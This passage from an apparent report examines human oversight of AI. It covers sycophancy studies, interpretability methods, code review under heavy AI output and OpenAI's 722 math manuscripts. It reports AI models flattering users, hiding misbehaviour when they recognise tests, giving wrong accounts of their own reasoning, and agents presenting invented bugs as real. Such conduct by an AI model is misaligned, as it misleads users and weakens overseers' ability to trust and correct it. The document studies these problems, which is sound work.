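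The study also measured feelings right after each tweet, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between political camps after two weeks to three months. But those experiments could not measure what happened in Poland, where the ranking changed the posts that politicians wrote for everyone.

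### Experiments on flattering models

OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering version of one of its models, but ordinary models flatter people too. Researchers have since studied how this flattery affects people and have found conflicting results.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The forum had decided against the writer of every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) describes one case, in which a person had left rubbish in a park with no bins. People on the forum said the person should have taken it home, but a model answered that hanging it on a tree branch was perfectly reasonable.

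In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Half talked to a flattering version and half to a version that disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. In another experiment, telling people that an answer came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence.

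These experiments had no neutral version, because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval. So some of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people more contrite. The study shows that the model's attitude matters, but not whether talking to a flattering model leaves people worse off than talking to nobody.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing an investment, forecasting share prices or deciding how much money to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more flattering. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's first leaning than against it, yet it moved people away from that leaning. Among those who used it, the gap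 between people who had started on opposite sides was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among those who decided alone.

This is probably because even a biased adviser can mention something the user had not considered. Accuracy rose slightly on tasks with a right answer. Extra flattery removed much of the benefit, but even the more flattering chatbot did not push people significantly further apart than no chatbot. Experts had expected almost none of this. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would drive people apart.

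The two studies can both be right. Someone deciding how to invest has little pride at stake and may welcome a new argument, whereas someone describing a fight with a sister wants to be told that the sister was at fault. Cheng and colleagues also compared flattery with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political topics, which fall somewhere between investment decisions and family fights. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes in that study, but models deliberately made flattering or critical sometimes did.

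When a task has a correct answer, flattery can do harm by leaving mistakes uncorrected. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had to discover a hidden rule. In the classic version of this task, a person sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two". The person tests similar sequences, such as 8, 10, 12, and grows more certain because each one fits, but the actual rule is "any rising numbers". In the experiment, talking to a popular chatbot on its default settings had a similar effect to receiving such confirming evidence. People became more confident but got no closer to the truth. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of beginners solving problems, a less flattering chatbot corrected more of their wrong beliefs than a more flattering one.

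Longer use may have effects that a single session can't show. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a flattering model as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their social lives. Most people who could choose a style of answer picked the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

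It is therefore still unclear whether user ratings will keep making models more flattering. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to stop, since people return to models that flatter them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and a comparison of 54 other models showed no clear trend towards more flattery over time. Perhaps people like a certain amount of flattery and current models already supply it, in which case training on their approval would keep flattery at roughly today's level. OpenAI's A/B test is some evidence against this idea, because users seemed to like a version that the company soon judged far too flattering.

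### How often, and how quickly

Cases like these show that human feedback can change a system in ways its designers did not want, and that the result can reach many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the April update, and Facebook had nearly three billion users in 2021. The cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people write about changes that went wrong and rarely about ones that worked.

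OpenAI's figure of five major updates is the closest available count. If the withdrawn update was one of the five, the observed failure rate is 20%, but with so few updates a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. That interval doesn't account for two biases. This model was chosen because it had failed, which makes the rate look too high, and the other four updates may have had unnoticed faults, which would make it too low.

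These surprises differed in kind. OpenAI's staff knew that models could become flatterers but failed to measure it in time. At Facebook, according to former employee James Barnes, the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. A better checklist would probably have caught OpenAI's problem, but it is less clear what would have caught Facebook's.

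The speed of correction also varied enormously:

| System | Released | Early warning | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Testers' unease before release | Full withdrawal, begun on 28 April |
| Facebook's ranking | January 2018 | User surveys in summer 2018 | Partial change in spring 2020, wider tests from August 2021 |

It helped OpenAI that the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, that users complained at once, and that the previous version was ready to be restored. Even so, OpenAI had already run a trial release meant to catch such faults, and it went ahead because the results were good. Rare or hidden faults would take longer to find. OpenAI took days to trace the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

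Facebook's delay had less to do with ignorance than with reluctance to reduce user interactions. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had been reshared far beyond their original author, and early tests of a related change reduced the spread of false content. Facebook adopted that change for civic and health information in 2020. When staff asked to extend it, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to an employee's memo, would not launch it if it significantly reduced the interactions that the formula was meant to increase. By then his researchers had understood the problem for at least a year, so faster research would not have helped much.

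## Do developers understand how their models work?

OpenAI noticed the flattery in its April 2025 update by observing the model's behaviour, and removed it by restoring an older version. Neither step required knowing what had changed inside the model. *Interpretability* research aims to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from the same month, Amodei called people's ignorance of how their own AI works essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Doctors used ether for a long time without knowing how it works, which suggests that he was exaggerating. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years, researchers would be able to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, much as doctors do with an MRI scan. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent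 to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts were right, researchers would gain this ability three to nine years after those systems appeared. Anthropic's own, more modest goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which its layers update in turn. The model's parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next, but these numbers, called its *activity*, change with the text. Researchers first studied single *neurons*, the units that compute such numbers, and hoped that each would stand for one thing. Some neurons did in models that recognise images. One, for example, responded to cars and drew on others that responded to wheels. But most neurons in language models respond to a mix of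 unrelated words and ideas.

The likely reason is *superposition*, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and must represent three concepts: bridges, music and anger. The activity of the two neurons defines a point on a plane, and each concept can have its own direction, 120 degrees from the others. Bridges are then (1, 0), music is (−0.5, 0.87) and anger is (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so no single label fits it. But a researcher who knows the directions can measure how far the activity points along each. For a text about bridges alone, the reading is 1 for bridges and −0.5 for the other two. If two concepts are present, each of those two reads 0.5, and if all three are present, they cancel out. The method therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, which is usually true of text.

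Researchers call such a direction a *feature*. To find features they don't already know about, they train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild the model's activity by adding up a few directions from a very large dictionary. In a simple version, training minimises

error in the rebuilt activity + *λ* × number of directions used

where a larger *λ* forces the autoencoder to use fewer directions. A person or another AI system then reads the passages in which each direction is most active and gives it a label. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million were at most about 3% of the total.

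A feature's label is a guess until researchers test it, usually with an *intervention*, in which they change the feature's activity and see what happens. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Researchers also look for *circuits*, which are groups of features that influence one another in steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it had used the Texas step to reach its answer. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was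 using a shortcut alongside the step-by-step route.

### How a model plans a rhyme

The same study examined how the model writes a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model produces one token at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that it looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

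To trace the computation, researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model, replacing its neurons with 30 million features that do roughly the same job. A correction term fixes the stand-in's errors in activity, but nobody can interpret that term. The stand-in also copies the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. A computer then calculates how much each feature contributed to the word "rabbit" and discards the weak connections, and a person sorts the remaining features into groups.

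The model had planned its rhyme before writing the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which set up a comparison that could end in "rabbit".

Next, the researchers intervened in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They could also make the line end in "green", a word from another poem, but only by intervening at the line break. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. This is good evidence because the researchers labelled the features before measuring the effects, and a wrong explanation would probably have failed the test. But they found planned words in only about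 half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method sometimes misses the plan.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture for one prompt, and longer to test it.

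Some of the explanations are useful to developers. By default, the model behaves as if it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names switch this default off. In one case, when asked for a paper by a researcher whose name it recognised, the model named a real paper that other people had written. The familiar name had apparently switched off this default without supplying the right answer. A developer who knows this has a better idea of where to look for false answers than one who knows only how often they occur.

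The study also found that a model's account of its own work can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku ran two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned to add and to explain addition in separate parts of its training, and nothing forced the two to match. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that reading a model's written reasoning has also become a less dependable way to understand it.

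Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite probably miss an important safety problem, so a clean result should not reassure anyone much. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden fault, and that a check misses 70% of such faults but never raises a false alarm. A clean result would then lower the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 15%.

| Share of hidden faults the check finds | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
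|---|---|
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 95% | 1% |

If a check that finds a quarter of faults turns up nothing, the 20% chance of a fault barely changes. With a check that finds half of them, the chance is still about one in nine. Meeting Anthropic's target of finding "most model problems" could therefore provide anything from mild reassurance to a near guarantee, depending on how large a majority the company had in mind.

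### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler tool

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this on prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They compared autoencoder features with a *linear probe*, a much simpler tool. To make a probe, a researcher collects examples of harmful and harmless prompts and has a computer find the single direction that best separates the model's activity on the two sets.

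The team expected the features to do better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe can use any accidental difference between its two sets of examples. A detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to do so. They tested both on new data, including tricks, new to both detectors, for disguising a harmful request.

The linear probe, the simpler tool, did better and was almost perfect even on the new prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost relevant information when it reconstructed the model's activity.

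Smith and colleagues could not tell which of several explanations was right. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn that concept. Other researchers have found more reasons to doubt autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, showed that simpler methods could match several of their apparent successes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data in which they knew every true feature, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

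The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the DeepMind data. The harmless examples included questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team fixed this before running the comparison that the linear probe won, so the autoencoders contributed to that result. Unlike a linear probe, an autoencoder can find things nobody thought to look for. This is a considerable advantage because the worry is about unforeseen behaviour, even if the autoencoder is worse at most other things.

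### Doing without a full explanation

Google DeepMind's team made autoencoder research a lower priority, and by late 2025 it had also given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that this goal still feels "far out of reach". The team now wants to solve particular safety problems with whatever methods work, trying the simplest first. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", as the podcast host Robert Wiblin summarizes his view.

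The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the misbehaviour rate on the company's usual tests had fallen to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests, which made the result less reassuring. Researchers compared the model's activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction while the model worked, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%.

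*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue that simple methods can beat elaborate ones. The case also supports the reply that developers can understand enough in time, because the researchers repaired a broken test with only a slight understanding of the model. But the 8% is hard to interpret, because subtracting a direction might itself make a model behave worse. Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty of such work.

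The change of course is evidence about one approach, not the whole field. Google DeepMind accepts that full reverse-engineering might still work with more time and investment. But if developers have to settle for partial explanations, they need to know which parts are missing, and they can't learn that from a successful repair.

### The words a model doesn't write

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduces an easy-to-use method for finding the words a model is ready to output, whether or not it ever outputs them.

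Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, starts with a small change to the activity at one layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters what the model is likely to write, now and later in the text. For each layer *ℓ*, the researchers calculate

*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>

where *h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> is the activity at that layer and *h*<sub>final</sub> is the activity at the last layer, which determines the next token. They average over 1,000 prompts, because in any one text a change might affect the output for reasons peculiar to that text. Multiplying a model's current activity by *J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that this activity generally makes the model more likely to say.

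In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. It copied the sentence correctly and wrote nothing about numbers, but it did the sum internally, step by step. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it showed the rest of "crookedly".

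Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these words or only contains traces of them. They asked it to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

In a broader test, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens can read and everything else. The readable part made up only 6–7% of the variation in the activity. Swapping in another concept's readable part put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the other 93% or so, at the same strength, did this in only 5%. This suggests that a small part of the activity largely controls what the model can report. Suppressing that part leaves the model fluent but worse at more complex reasoning. The researchers compare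 it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes a thought available to the rest of the brain, though they take no position on whether models have experiences.

The lens can be used in safety testing. In some tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model had apparently recognised the situation as artificial, and removing those words sometimes led the model to misbehave. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick" even on prompts where the model's visible behaviour was unremarkable.

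The researchers also used their account to predict the result of a new kind of training. If a model reasons with words it might say, then teaching it what to say when asked to reflect should change how it behaves even when nobody asks. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied Anthropic's ethical principles. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on reports about software bugs that an agent had invented. Scores ranged from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training, then rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection. Removing the same directions from the model before this training made no difference.

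This is better evidence of understanding than a label on a feature, because the researchers predicted an effect, produced it and then mostly reversed it. But on a second test of deception, removing the words reversed only part of the improvement, so the words don't account for all of it.

A great deal remains unexplained:

- The lens can name only concepts that fit in one token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear clearly at all.
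- It gives a list of words without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a fact about spiders or to a question about them.
- Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and sometimes makes no sense in later ones. The researchers don't know whether the fault lies in the tool or in their ability to recognise what the model is representing.
- Nobody knows what causes a concept to enter the workspace, or how to predict which tasks will use it.

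The lens is limited as a safeguard because models do well-practised tasks without using the workspace. A harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might not show up there either. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the workspace is enough to catch a dangerous plan. Anthropic produced the study, mainly about its own models, but outsiders can try the lens on open models. Anthropic also published comments from invited experts, including two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory (*External commentary*).

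### Whether the gap is widening

Interpretability has clearly improved. In 2024 Anthropic could amplify a model's representation of a bridge, in 2025 it could trace how a model planned a rhyme, and in 2026 it could follow a sum that the model never wrote down. The newest tool, the lens, is also much quicker to use. A person needs hours to analyze a circuit, while the lens needs one multiplication per layer once somebody has calculated the averages.

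Anthropic's circuits explain how a model chose one word, but an agent may now produce about 500,000 tokens on a single task. At an hour per token, explaining all of them would take one person 250 years. Explaining only the tokens that matter would be enough, but someone has to identify them, and the decisive step may be spread over thousands. Google DeepMind reports that most existing methods struggle with large models, long reasoning and agents that use tools. Horvitz and West also expect models to become harder to understand, but they don't measure the trend either.

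Researchers understand more about models than they used to, but there is also more to understand. They have a rough index of capability but no agreed, comparable scale for understanding. The number of features found is a poor substitute, because 30 million features may include many useless ones. The accuracy with which an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity isn't much help either. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving such figures and later concluded that it had learned little about whether the method was useful.

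A better measure would have to test predictions that can fail. For example, one team can secretly train a flaw into a model for other teams to find, as several tried to do in an exercise that Amodei describes. Their findings can then be checked against a known answer, which real models lack. But a flaw planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that training produced by accident, so researchers would also need to predict how ordinary models behave in new situations.

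The measure would also need a comparison group that can question the model but not examine its internals. In the exercise, only some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. If a team that can only question the model finds the fault just as often, finding it is weak evidence of how well anyone understands the model's internal workings.

The cases have to be a fair sample that includes failures. The figure of "about a quarter" is valuable partly because few researchers publish similar figures, though it covers only the prompts that one team happened to try. Common behaviour should also count for more than rare behaviour. Smith and colleagues make this point about features. Suppose 900 rare features are easy to interpret and 100 common ones are not. A simple count gives a score of 90%, but if the common features account for 80% of the activity, the score should be nearer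 20%.

Finally, the test would have to repeat the same amount of work on successive models. Otherwise a company could appear to understand its models better just because it had hired more people. Suppose that teams get 100 hours to find 40 planted faults, using old and new tools on old and new models:

| | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 tools | 12 found | 6 found |
| 2026 tools | 24 found | 14 found |

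In these invented results, the tools find twice as many faults in the old model as they did a year earlier. The new model is also much harder to understand, since the old tools find only half as many faults in it as in the old model. Whether understanding is keeping pace with development depends on how well each year's tools work on that year's model, and the number of faults they find rises from 12 to 14. With only 40 faults to find, that difference could easily be due to chance, so a real test would need several hundred.

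Such a test could show whether developers, with the same effort, understand each new model better or worse than the last. It could not measure the gap between capability and understanding as a single number, because faults found and points on a capability index are different units. The test's main weakness is that somebody has to think of the faults before planting them, so a team could find all 40 and still miss a kind that nobody had imagined.

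## Can people still follow the work that builds the models?

A team can know exactly how it built a model while knowing very little about what happens inside it. Preparing data, writing training code and running experiments are ordinary engineering, and when people did this work themselves, somebody could usually explain it. AI now writes most of the new code at the leading companies, and it is unclear how much of it people read.

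### Too hard to understand or too much to read

For about ten years, researchers have studied how people could supervise AI systems whose work is too advanced for any expert to judge, but Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to become a problem first. If carefully reading one change to a company's code takes 15 minutes and a team's agents make 300 changes a day, nine or ten people would have to read them full-time. Each person would see only about a tenth of the changes, and faults often come from the way separate changes interact.

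Some people at the companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who loses track of the work on days when everything breaks. These few remarks don't show how common this is, and no frontier company publishes figures on how well its staff understand what their agents produce.

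Bodkin and colleagues measured code review in AI projects from 224 organisations that publish their code. Programmers submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main version. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and a slightly smaller share of those with it. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the 2024 rate for pull requests without detectable AI use, and to 36% for those with it.

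If total output grew about as much as the median contributor's, reviewers were writing perhaps 10% to 30% more comments than before, spread over roughly three times as much code. So they had probably not become lazier. The exception was 42 accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, usually through automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by 2026.

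Another study of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found less review. Most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without any explicit review, and contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster than core members. The two studies covered different projects, which may explain why their findings differ.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, just over double.

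AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and the early adopters were already unusually productive. He et al. therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same that month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level, though some other methods give lower estimates. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

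The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The table's figures are approximate because they come from applying the company's review rates to every 100 pull requests it handled in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
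| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, examining 84% of pull requests, up from 19%. Approval without comment may sometimes follow a careful reading. But *Flow-by-Flow* also predicts such approvals when volume persistently exceeds capacity, because review then continues in name only.

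### What a flat revert rate can show

Despite all this, the company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

A flat revert rate is good evidence that the company did not start shipping many obvious failures, because somebody would have undone them. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. They see these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that the measures miss slower damage.

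The revert rate shows very little about understanding. Two teams could each revert 2% of their changes even if only one had somebody who could explain every part of its code. Their rates would differ only once something broke in an unfamiliar way or a customer wanted a change that affected several parts at once. A team that reads less of its code may even revert less, because somebody has to notice a fault and trace it before reverting the change. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, since AI reviewers now help decide what to merge.

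The company makes business software, where a serious mistake often causes a visible failure. A mistake in training code may instead produce a model that works but behaves slightly differently than its makers intended. Bodkin and colleagues warn that developers may be unable to detect such flaws in a trained model, and that removing them means training it again.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

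Reviewers need certain skills to catch faults, and people used to learn many of those skills by writing code. The Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people still learn them when AI helps with the coding.

The 52 developers in the main experiment all knew Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A random half had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

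The group with AI averaged 4.15 points less on the 27-point quiz, a gap Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. It did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned more because of this.

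Results varied a great deal with how people used the assistant:

| How they used it | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
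| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The most interesting comparison is between the top and fourth rows, because both groups let AI write the code. Those who then asked questions about the code spent four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as well. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so perhaps those who asked were more curious and would have learned more anyway.

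The experiment lasted about an hour and tested a new skill, so it can't show whether experienced engineers lose understanding they already have. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, says in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) that his ability to write code by hand is slowly fading, though he considers reviewing code a separate skill. He also advises people to watch agents "like a hawk", because their errors have become subtle and conceptual.

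For *Theory of Developer Momentum*, Starr, Mann and Storey (2026) interviewed 12 professional developers, then discussed the results in eight further interviews. They write that creating code and understanding it are "no longer naturally coupled". They use the term *cognitive debt* for understanding that a team skips now and has to make up later, when it needs to change the code safely. Their evidence of harm comes mainly from earlier work, such as a laboratory study in which all 12 developers who tried to repair code from GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool, found it harder than repairing their own, and three could not finish.

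Developers are probably least able to judge AI's work when it goes beyond what they could do themselves. In August 2026, 331 Microsoft developers answered a survey question about what AI had newly let them do. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) classed 37% of the answers as work the developers had previously lacked the skill or time to do. They warn that such developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. They inferred this risk and did not count how many developers fit the description. Many answers also described learning new skills with AI's help.

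### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts are not part of the work of building models, but they show what happens when AI produces research far faster than experts can read it, in a field where automatic checking works unusually well.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each manuscript took a working week to check, one expert would need about 15 years to check all 722. More experts would help, but few people are qualified to check any particular result.

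Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI translated the proofs of about 42% of the main results into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that an OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

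Errors appeared immediately after the release. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised another 14. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The share with errors may be higher, since OpenAI had not fully verified about half of the results.

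Once Lean has checked a proof, a mathematician can know that the formal statement follows from its assumptions without reading the proof. But somebody still has to read the statement and its definitions. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator defined "prime" as "odd number", Lean would accept a one-line proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof would be valid, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be unproved. Still, reading a page of definitions is much quicker than reading a hundred pages of proof.

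Lean does not check whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which every argument had a Lean certificate. Scientific American reports that experts read the nearly 250 pages and found that two of the most exciting results used other people's recent ideas without proper citation. They found this within days for ten results, but checking 372 families will take much longer.

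A proof can also be machine-checked without anyone understanding why the result is true. Mathematicians care about this because they often reuse a proof's method on other problems. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The mathematics may have been too hard for him, or the paper may just have been badly written, in which case a better explanation would fix the problem. OpenAI has promised better explanations in future releases and money for workshops on the results.

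Karpathy warned in October that AI was producing work faster than people could review it, and he gave the manuscripts as an example. Business Today quotes him as saying that people were still doing "archeology" on the Hugging Face attack months later, and that mathematicians might be studying the manuscripts for a while. He said that thousands of agents working together make the work harder to review and understand. Reviewing the attack was more urgent than reviewing the manuscripts, because OpenAI needed to know what its agents had done before it ran them again.

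### Whether machines can do the reading

In March, Karpathy had drawn a more optimistic conclusion from the same imbalance. After he had spent months tuning a small model's training by hand, an agent working overnight found improvements he had missed. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports his advice that researchers remove themselves from the process wherever an objective measure exists.

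People already rely on code they never read. Programmers use a program called a *compiler* to translate their code into instructions for the machine, and hardly anyone has read those instructions for decades. If automated tests, proof checkers and AI reviewers are reliable enough, reading code written by AI could become just as unnecessary.

The comparison with compilers works when somebody can say exactly what counts as a correct result. A programming language has precise rules, and millions of people use the same compiler, so they find its faults and its makers fix them. An engineer who asks an agent to "improve the training data" has given it no such rules. A test checks only what its writer thought of, and Karpathy himself says that models do worse in "softer" areas that are hard to measure.

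AI reviewers can comment on things that tests don't cover, and they can keep up with the volume of changes. But they may share the blind spots of the models that wrote the code, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate them. A company could check its AI reviewer by having people read a random sample of the changes it approves. If it approves 10,000 changes and people find no serious fault in a sample of 100, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% contain a serious fault that people can recognise. That still allows for nearly 300 bad changes. If people read 1,000 and again found none, the limit would fall to about 0.3%, or 30 bad changes, but the reading would take ten times as long.

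Even if a reviewer could guarantee that the work was right, the engineers might still be unable to explain what they had built or predict what would happen if they changed it.

### Auditing people instead of code

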